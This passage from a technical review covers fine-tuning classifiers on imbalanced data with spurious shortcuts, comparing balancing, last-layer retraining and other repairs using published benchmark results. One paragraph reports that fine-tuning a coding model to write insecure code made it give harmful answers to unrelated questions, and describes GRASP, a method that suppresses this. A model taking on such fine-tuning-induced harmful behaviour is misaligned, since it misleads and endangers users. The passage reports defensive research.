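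A short calculation shows why. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its logits larger. Suppose it multiplies them by *s*, and let *m* be the original gap between an example's correct and incorrect logits. The example's loss is then about e^(−*sm*), and giving it a weight of 9 yields

9e^(−*sm*) = e^(−*s*(*m* − ln 9/*s*))

The weight has the same effect as narrowing the gap by 2.2/*s*, so training puts more emphasis on that example. At *s* = 1 the gap narrows by 2.2, which is a large change, but at *s* = 100 it narrows by only 0.022. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how this effect fades.

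The effect of the logit-adjusted loss fades for the same reason, since the loss adds a constant to logits that keep growing. Mor and Carmon note that, after long enough training, it reaches the same solution as ordinary cross-entropy. A margin loss divides the gap between logits instead of adding to it, so its effect lasts. Adjusting the logits after training also works on a fully trained model, although *τ* may need to be larger when the logits are large.

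In Mor and Carmon's analysis, neither post-hoc logit adjustment nor the margin loss was always better. Logit adjustment did better when all classes were equally easy to recognise or the common ones were easier, while the margin loss could do better in other cases. Their experiments used images, including some with a fine-tuned version of the pre-trained model CLIP, so the comparison may not carry over to text.

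Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, preserved some of the effect of class weights, but dropout did not. This fits the calculation, since dropout does not stop the logits from growing. Subsetting had a lasting effect because it changes which examples the model has to fit.

The fading effect of weights may not matter in a short fine-tuning run. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, models with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually train BERT for three or four. But Byrd and Lipton used plain gradient descent, and the next study found harm in much shorter runs.

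### What happens with long training

LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing on three datasets with known shortcuts. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They trained until the loss was close to zero, without early stopping, to measure the full effect of overfitting. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

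| Dataset | Common class | Rare class | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds: 3,498 on land, 184 on water | Waterbirds: 1,057 on water, 56 on land | 3.3 |
| CelebA | Not blond: 71,629 women, 66,874 men | Blond: 22,880 women, 1,387 men | 5.7 |
| CivilComments | Not toxic: 148,186 without an identity mention, 90,337 with one | Toxic: 12,731 without an identity mention, 17,784 with one | 7.8 |

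With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell sharply during training, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the smallest group in the rare class, such as blond men. If each epoch drew as many images as the dataset holds, 20 epochs of upsampling on CelebA would show each blond person about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. Such repetition makes it easy to memorise the 1,387 blond men, as Sagawa and colleagues' large networks did. The fading effect of the weights could also explain part of the decline, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

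Subsetting worked well on CelebA. It discarded over 80% of the images of non-blond people but kept every image of a blond man, which raised blond men's share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Discarding those images also lost little useful data, because the non-blond class contained tens of thousands of both women and men.

On Waterbirds, subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy. The common class, land birds, included a small group that the model needed for training, 184 images of land birds on water. Cutting the class to the size of the rare one left only about 56 of these images. Subsetting is therefore risky when the common class contains a small group, which the developer may not know about.

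### Mixing subsetting and upsampling

To get some of the benefits of both methods, LaBonte and colleagues proposed a mixture:

1. Choose a class ratio between 1:1 and the original, such as 2:1.
2. Discard random examples from the larger class until the data has that ratio.
3. Upsample from what remains, so that batches are balanced on average.

On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture keeps about 2,226 land birds, of which about 111 are on water. Each waterbird then appears in training twice as often as each land bird, compared with 3.3 times with upsampling alone. Drawing 2:1 batches from the full dataset gave worse results, so the first two steps matter.

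| Dataset | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2:1 mixture | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Subsetting | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 3:1 mixture | 77.6% |

The mixture did not beat subsetting on CelebA, but it avoided much of the decline seen with upsampling.

Choosing the ratio by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which most developers do not have. LaBonte and colleagues therefore also tried worst-class accuracy, the lowest recall of any class on validation data. Selecting by it led to the same method and ratio as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Selecting by another score that needs no group labels led to upsampling on Waterbirds, which gave 79.9%.

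This result is encouraging, but the Waterbirds evidence is weaker than it looks. Each class in that dataset's validation images is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the shortcut doesn't work there, and worst-class accuracy reflects performance on the small groups even without group labels. CelebA and CivilComments are more realistic tests because their validation data contains nearly the same correlations as their training data.

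Balancing also changed the effect of model size. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports that, with mixture balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% to 81.1% as the network grew from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters. Without suitable balancing, larger models could do worse on the smallest groups.

### Early stopping and tuning

Idrissi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about upsampling by tuning it carefully. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They balanced groups as well as classes, and compared these simple methods with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

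| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 79.7% | 85.5% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Class subsetting | 79.9% | 82.4% | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Class upsampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Group subsetting | 85.6% | 89.1% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group upsampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

With tuning, class upsampling did at least as well as no balancing on every dataset. However, differences of two or three points in this table may be noise. MultiNLI's three classes were already almost equal in size, so class subsetting removed only about 300 of 206,000 examples, yet it scored 2.7 points lower than no balancing.

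Tuning can matter more than balancing. On CelebA, the tuned model without balancing scored higher than LaBonte and colleagues' best balanced model, which was trained without early stopping, although the two studies used different networks. Tuning for average accuracy can also erase all the gains from balancing. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 13.1 points for class upsampling and 24.4 for class subsetting.

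The stopping point was especially important for upsampling. Group upsampling produced its best models after about 6 of 60 epochs on CelebA and 3 of 360 on Waterbirds, while group subsetting produced its best Waterbirds model after about 175 epochs. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, group subsetting lost only 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 for group upsampling.

Using group labels does not prevent the decline either. Zhang reports that in long runs, group-balanced upsampling and upweighting both collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, and upweighting also collapsed on MultiNLI.

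A developer who uses upsampling or upweighting should therefore save checkpoints often and keep the one with the highest recall on its worst class. Stopping very early hurts performance on rare classes and counterexamples to shortcuts, because models learn these late. With only a dozen positives in the validation data, recall is too noisy to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints, and cross-validation is a safer way to choose the number of training steps.

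### Improving ordinary training instead

Balancing may be unnecessary if the rest of the training procedure is good enough. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues trained image networks with small batches, strong data augmentation and label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. With this recipe, training without rebalancing scored higher than both upweighting and resampling on all seven image datasets.

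The gap varied widely. On CINIC-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 100 was 78.6% with ordinary training, 71.4% with upweighting and 72.1% with resampling. On skin-cancer images, the three methods were within half a percentage point of one another. All methods used the same training recipe, which may have suited ordinary training best.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that ordinary training could fit all the rare examples, so the difficulty was generalising to new ones. This supports the view that repeating rare examples encourages memorisation. They also found that small batches worked better on highly imbalanced data, even though such batches often contain no rare examples. Small batches may slow early training but reduce overfitting by the end.

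Pre-training helped more on imbalanced data than on balanced data, which is encouraging for anyone fine-tuning a pre-trained model. However, the researchers studied image and tabular data and left language models to future work.

### Mixed results on text

Some results on text support balancing. In Idrissi and colleagues' tuned comparison, class upsampling raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.3% to 67.5%. Balancing also seemed to help in Wang and colleagues' threat-level study, though they gave no scores for the full data.

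Event detection provides a counterexample. The task is to find the words in a sentence that refer to an event and assign each to a type. In *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA*, Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim (2026) fine-tuned BERT with LoRA and tested plain upsampling of their training data. Their main dataset has 168 event types, many of them rare.

| Training data | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
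|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 53.0% |
| Upsampled | 65.1% | 48.2% |

The 4.8-point drop in macro-F1 is substantial, especially since upsampling should help the rare types that macro-F1 emphasises, though Al Monsur and colleagues call it slight. The comparison seems to rest on a single run of each model. Elsewhere in the paper, BERT with the same LoRA rank and apparently no upsampling has a macro-F1 of 55.0%, two points above the figure here, so chance or other settings could explain part of the difference.

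Memorisation is a plausible cause, because upsampling a type with only a few sentences repeats them many times and may teach the model their particular wording. Al Monsur and colleagues did not test milder upsampling or report when the best checkpoint occurred, so the result counts against plain upsampling more than against balancing in general.

### Synthetic examples of the rare class

Instead of repeating rare examples, a developer can ask a language model to paraphrase them or write new ones. Paraphrases vary the wording, while new examples can describe situations that the original data lacks. New examples could add more information, but they are also more likely to be mislabeled or unrealistic.

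When a language model writes extra examples for the minority class, its style can become a shortcut. Suppose it writes 80 positives to balance 10 real ones against 90 real negatives. A classifier that only detects the language model's style would get 170 of the 180 training examples right, or 94%, while missing all 10 real positives. The style predicts the label because only one class contains synthetic text. Having the same language model rewrite a similar share of the negatives would remove this cue.

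To find out whether synthetic text helps, one could train three models on the same real examples: one without balancing, one with repeated positives added, and one with an equal number of synthetic positives added instead. All three need the same number of training steps and a test set of real cases only. If the third model does better than the second, the new wording or content helped, since both models had the same class balance.

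The Nigerian health-rumour experiment does not allow this comparison, because its researchers added paraphrases and weighted the loss at the same time.

Controlled experiments on images suggest that gains from synthetic examples may be modest. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested a method that creates examples of rare classes by altering images of common ones. With the same training recipe, its accuracy was within one point of ordinary training on every dataset, sometimes above and sometimes below. Text generated by a language model may help more, because the model can draw on knowledge from its own training, but these experiments did not test that.

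### Choosing a method

The best method depends mainly on how many rare examples there are and what the common class contains.

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The model ranks cases well but rarely predicts the rare class | A lower threshold, or logit adjustment with several classes |
| The rare class has thousands of examples, and the common class has no important small groups | Subsetting |
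| The common class may contain small but important groups | A 2:1 or 3:1 mixture |
| The rare class has only a few dozen examples | Ordinary training with tuned settings, then upsampling or mild weights with early stopping |
| The model must train for a long time | Subsetting, a mixture or a margin loss |

The fourth row is the least certain. Even Waterbirds, the smallest dataset in the two worst-group studies, has 1,113 examples in its rare class. With 30 positives and 270 negatives, subsetting would leave 60 examples, and the result could depend heavily on which negatives remained. Training on several random subsets would show how much. All of these methods except moving the threshold can also distort the predicted probabilities, so the model may need recalibration.

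### Why balanced classes can still contain a shortcut

Class balancing changes how common each label is but leaves its relationship to the shortcut intact. In CelebA's original training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. After subsetting to balance the classes, about 65% of the women and 11% of the men are. Balancing multiplies both odds by the same number, so the odds of being blond are 15 times as high for women as for men both before and after.

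Balancing the classes can even make the shortcut more useful. In the original data, labelling every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" is right for 55% of images, below the 85% for always answering "not blond". In the balanced data, this rule is right for 71% of images, while always giving the same answer is right for 50%.

Subsetting a small dataset can also remove the evidence against a shortcut. In the first section's worked example, only 3 of the 90 negatives contain the cue. If a developer keeps 10 negatives at random, there is a 70% chance that all three are dropped. Every training example with the cue would then be positive, and only the two positives without the cue would contradict the shortcut.

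MultiNLI's three classes are equally common even before any examples are discarded, but the dataset still contains a shortcut, since 76% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 67.6% to 78.0%, while group subsetting reached only 68.9%. Subsetting cut all six groups to the size of the smallest, which had 1,521 pairs, and so kept only 9,126 of about 206,000. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that such strict balancing was too severe for a cue that appears in few examples.

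Balancing groups can work with little data when the groups are less imbalanced. On Waterbirds, group subsetting left 56 images in each of four groups, 224 in total, and gave the highest score in the table. But balancing requires someone to identify the shortcut, label it and find enough examples that contradict it.

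## Retraining the last layer and other repairs for shortcuts

Balancing groups throughout training takes many counterexamples to the shortcut, and a small, skewed dataset may contain fewer than ten. Fitting only a new output layer can work with fewer counterexamples because it has far fewer weights. Izmailov and colleagues refitted output layers to measure what a model had represented, but a developer can also use the refitted layer in the model.

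### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed this repair under the name deep feature reweighting:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the model and save its final activation vector for each example in a much smaller second dataset, with equal numbers from every group.
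3. Discard the output layer and fit a logistic regression to the saved vectors, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The second dataset came from the validation data. It held about 500 images for Waterbirds and 182 from each group for CelebA.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
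|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut works, so relying on it less should lower them somewhat. That is worthwhile only if the shortcut will be less reliable when the model is used.

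The penalty limits overfitting, as it does with a probe. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%. The repair also works after poor fine-tuning. A new output layer raised one Waterbirds model's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

A new output layer cannot use information that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit with synthetic images that showed a simple digit above a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network's activations no longer distinguished cars from trucks well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

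### Keeping counterexamples out of fine-tuning

A developer with only a few counterexamples has to decide whether to fine-tune on them or save them for retraining the output layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tried both. The table shows worst-group accuracy, and the two middle rows use the same counterexamples.

| Data for fine-tuning | Data for the new output layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
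|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | None (original layer) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 65.9% |
| All training data | Balanced part of the same data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Training data without the minority groups | Balanced part of the full training data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 66.5% | 73.0% |
| All training data | Balanced held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 74.7% |

Saving the counterexamples raised worst-group accuracy by more than 8 points on CelebA and CivilComments and made almost no difference on Waterbirds. A new output layer, like a probe, works less well on test data if it is fitted to examples the network saw during fine-tuning.

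This suggests that a developer with 20 counterexamples should leave them out of fine-tuning. The main risk is that removing them might leave too few examples of the rare class to learn from.

### Refitting with fewer group labels

Balancing the groups requires someone to label the shortcut in each example. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested alternatives that need less labeling. In one, they balanced only the classes in the held-out data. In another, they picked the held-out examples on which the fully trained model and an earlier checkpoint disagreed most, and requested labels only for those. They then tuned the existing output layer on this small set.

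| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training, output layer not refitted | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Output layer refitted, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Output layer tuned on random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Output layer tuned on disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Output layer refitted, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

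The CivilComments scores are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who divided the comments into more groups.

Retraining on examples chosen by disagreement worked almost as well as full group balancing with as few as 20 new class labels, although the researchers still used a small group-labelled set to choose settings. Choosing examples at random worked nearly as well as disagreement on three of the datasets. On CelebA, the results of random selection varied by 6.4 points between runs, which was more than the gap between the two methods. Disagreement showed its clearest benefit on MultiNLI.

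LaBonte and colleagues also split ordinary training data, using 95% for class-balanced fine-tuning and 5% to refit the output layer. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on three datasets but lowered it on MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues later found that refitting helps only when the held-out data is more balanced than the training data, which makes this result harder to rely on. The method is also of little use on a small dataset, because with 300 examples and 10% positives, the 5% portion would contain one or two positives.

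### Tuning fewer weights

Last-layer retraining leaves the body of the model as fine-tuning made it. Another approach is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the body in the first place. If *v* is the difference between the two rows of a two-class head, the gradient of the loss with respect to an example's final activation vector is

(*p* − *y*) *v*

where *p* is the predicted probability of the positive class and *y* is 1 or 0. A new head has random weights, so the first updates push the body in an arbitrary direction. Training the head first gives *v* a useful direction and makes *p* − *y* smaller before the body starts to change. ValizadehAslani, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning*, cite theoretical work by Kumar and colleagues from the same year, which found that tuning a whole model can distort its pre-trained features and hurt accuracy on unfamiliar data.

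ValizadehAslani and colleagues adapted the idea to imbalanced classes. They first trained only BERT's head and final layer, using a loss that enforces wider margins for rare classes, and then fine-tuned the whole model with ordinary cross-entropy. In one experiment, they trained on film-review sentences with five positives for every negative and tested on a nearly balanced set of 872 sentences.

| Method | F1, rare class | F1, common class | Micro-F1 |
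|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.882 |
| Margin loss throughout | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.887 |
| Two stages | 0.886 | 0.904 | 0.896 |

The two-stage models classified about 12 more test sentences correctly than ordinarily fine-tuned models, averaged over five runs. They also trained for an extra epoch, which could explain some of the gain. The advantage was larger with ten positives per negative and disappeared when the classes were nearly equal. Even the rare class had about 7,500 training sentences, so the experiment is weak evidence about a class with 30.

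Keeping the body of the network frozen throughout can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues trained an output layer on balanced data, using an image network that had never trained on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 88.3% when the network had first been fine-tuned on CelebA in the ordinary way. Retraining more of the fine-tuned network on the small balanced set did not help. Retraining the last block of layers from scratch gave 83.0%, and retraining all layers from scratch gave 77.8%. Tuning a pre-trained network directly on the balanced set gave 84.4%.

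These results favour tuning the whole model on the larger, biased dataset and then only the output layer on the small, balanced one. Full training works better when the output layer is not the main problem. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 77.7%, three points above last-layer retraining. In another test, an image network classified 21% of objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Training a new output layer raised that share to 34%, while training the whole network on images with altered textures raised it to 81%.

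### Just Train Twice and its assumption

Some methods try to find the counterexamples automatically. The best known is Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples that it misclassifies, and trains a second model on data where those examples appear more often. The method assumes that the first model's errors are mostly cases where the shortcut fails.

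Label skew can break this assumption. In the first section's worked example, the errors depend on when the first model stops:

| State of the first model | Training errors | What the second model sees more often |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "negative" | 10 positives, 8 of them with the cue | The whole rare class |
| Relies on the cue | 2 positives without the cue, 3 negatives with it | The counterexamples |
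| Has memorised the data | None | Nothing |

In the first state, the method only upsamples the rare class and leaves the shortcut in place. Mislabelled examples are another problem because they also count as errors.

The assumption that an early model relies most on the shortcut can fail on large datasets too. It failed on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell during training. When they tuned an output layer on an early model's errors, worst-group accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 79.1% when they tuned it on disagreements.

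Just Train Twice also needs group labels to choose settings such as the stopping point. With them, it reached 81.1% on CelebA in results compiled by Kirichenko and colleagues, compared with 46.9% for ordinary training. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) chose settings without group labels and trained all models from scratch. Just Train Twice then scored 42.1% on CelebA, below ordinary training's 50.5%.

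Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, make the same criticism of label-free methods in general, and add that most of them fail when some groups are missing from the training data. Their alternative extends logit adjustment. If *z* is the value of the shortcut, training adds

ln *P*(*y* | *z*)

to the score for each class *y*, and the developer drops this term at prediction time. In the worked example, the term favours "positive" by ln(8/3) = 0.98 when the cue is present and "negative" by ln(87/2) = 3.77 when it is absent. The added term already accounts for the cue, so the model gains little by detecting it.

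When nobody has labelled *z*, the method instead uses the predictions of a simple classifier on frozen, self-supervised features. This classifier has the same weakness as the first model in Just Train Twice. If it always predicts the common class, *P*(*y* | *z*) is the class frequency, and the method reduces to ordinary logit adjustment. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the method on images.

### Interpolated learning

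Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also start from the errors of a small model but use them differently. For each example that the small model gets right, the method picks a random example of the same class that it gets wrong. It then mixes their activation vectors, *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ:

*h* = (1 − *λ*)*h*ᵢ + *λh*ⱼ

Here *λ* is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the first example always contributes more. The label stays the same, but the shortcut predicts it less reliably. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

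| Method | HANS | CivilComments, minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Interpolated learning | 75.6% | 73.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by only 0.3 points. Gains also appeared in six larger BERT-style and T5 models and two GPT-2 models, with up to 3 billion parameters.

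In another experiment, with 5% of the training labels changed at random, interpolated learning kept 64.8% accuracy on MNLI, while ordinary fine-tuning fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. This result is harder to believe, because changing so few labels should not normally halve a model's accuracy.

The main tests used large datasets, although CivilComments has imbalanced classes. The closest to a small dataset was RTE, which has about 2,500 training pairs. Its accuracy on data from other domains rose from 57.9% to 60.6%. A rare class may have too few examples to mix. In the worked example, all eight positives with the cue would have to be mixed with the same two positives without it.

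### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut predicts most labels. A generative classifier learns *P*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the whole input given the class, so it has to model the target signal as well as the shortcut. For text, Li and colleagues put a special class token at the start of each document and trained a language model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new document, they tried each class token and chose the one that made the document most probable.

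| Dataset | Ordinary, worst group | Generative, worst group | Ordinary, average | Generative, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The average accuracy on CivilComments is below the 89% that always answering "not toxic" would get. One likely reason is that the text classifier compares the document's probability under each class without multiplying by how common the class is, so it treats toxic and non-toxic comments as equally likely in advance, much as a class-balanced model does.

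Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so their comparison excludes pre-training, which matters a great deal on a small dataset. A pre-trained network with a new output layer reached 92.9% accuracy on Waterbirds' worst group, well above the generative classifier. All three datasets have imbalanced classes, but the smallest has about 4,800 training images.

### GRASP

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the shortcut in the weights instead of the examples. Their method, GRASP, assumes that a confounding factor, such as a consistent tone or attitude, pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. It has three steps:

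1. Fine-tune with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, find the strongest single pattern in the update. This is the product *uv*ᵀ of the first pair of singular vectors.
3. Discard the update and fine-tune again, removing that pattern from every gradient *G* by replacing it with *G* − (*u*ᵀ*Gv*)*uv*ᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it had already learned along this direction, but fine-tuning can no longer strengthen it.

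In the largest test, the researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model to write insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers were harmful, and it wrote insecure code on 93.9% of test prompts. With GRASP, none of its coherent answers were harmful, and it still wrote insecure code on 92.3% of test prompts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced harmful answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

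A third test used 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics from 0.34 to 0.47. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.40. The GRASP model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 for the untuned model.

All three tests involved generating text, not classifying it, and a two-class task probably violates the method's assumptions. The theory guarantees that the overlap between the pattern found and the true confounder is at least

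1 − 2*m*/(*a*√*r*) − an error that shrinks as 1/√*N*

where *m* is the size of the average task gradient, *a* is the average strength of the confounder, *r* is the number of directions in which the task pushes, and *N* is the number of examples. If the task pushes mainly in one direction, *r* is close to 1 and the guarantee is empty unless *a* is more than twice *m*. The strongest pattern could then be the target signal itself, or the general push towards the common class, and removing it would make the classifier worse. The last term would also be about five times as large with 300 examples as with the 7,049 medical conversations.

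### Other ways to suppress a shortcut

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang look for activation patterns that lead a model to give the same answer to examples from different classes. They then refit the output layer so that these patterns alone no longer predict the label. The search uses errors on held-out data, and a small dataset may have only a handful of these.

In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) use topic labels from GPT-4o to remove information about a text's topic from the model's activations. This raised F1 by about 10 points on IMDB film reviews and 2 points on Yelp reviews. Their set-up assumes that the classes are equally common. They also point out that a shortcut can be worth keeping if the model will only see data with the same correlation. Their method can strengthen a shortcut as well as suppress it.

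*Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (Zuo, Mak and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in addressing imbalance and misleading features together on small datasets, including one with 52 people and the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Its method adds a penalty equal to the difference between the two classes' average losses and gives more weight to the class with the higher loss. The method targets features that are informative about one class but not the other. With two classes, no feature can meet the paper's formal definition, because the two probabilities sum to one and any evidence for one class is evidence against the other. The penalty can still help a neglected class, but it would miss a shortcut that works equally well for both.

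### Collecting counterexamples instead

The simple alternative is to find more examples that break the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues measured how many are needed to train a new output layer. On CelebA, for example, they started with 92 images in each group, then replaced some of the blond men with blond women. Across the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced 67% of the total gain on average.

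On CelebA, a quarter comes to 23 blond men. The same sampling rule gives about 75 examples for each of the worst groups on MultiNLI and 130 on CivilComments, so "a few dozen" may be too low an estimate for text. On Waterbirds, results were unreliable with fewer than ten examples. These experiments also began with networks fine-tuned on thousands of examples or more, and a model tuned on 300 may have weaker features.

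Finding counterexamples can take a lot of labelling when one class is rare. In the worked example, 3 of the 11 cases with the cue are negative, so labelling about 90 new cases with the cue should yield 25 negatives. Only 2 of the 89 cases without the cue are positive, so finding 25 of those would mean labelling about 1,100. Editing the cue out of existing positives takes much less work, if the text stays natural. Labelling the cases on which an early and a late checkpoint disagree may also help, since LaBonte and colleagues found that these cases include a larger share of worst-group examples than the full dataset does.

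Testing a repair requires holding out some counterexamples. If the repaired model gets 20 of 25 held-out counterexamples right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on counterexamples runs from 61% to 91%. A test of this size is enough to detect a large improvement over a model that failed on nearly all of them, but not to choose between two repairs that differ by a few points.
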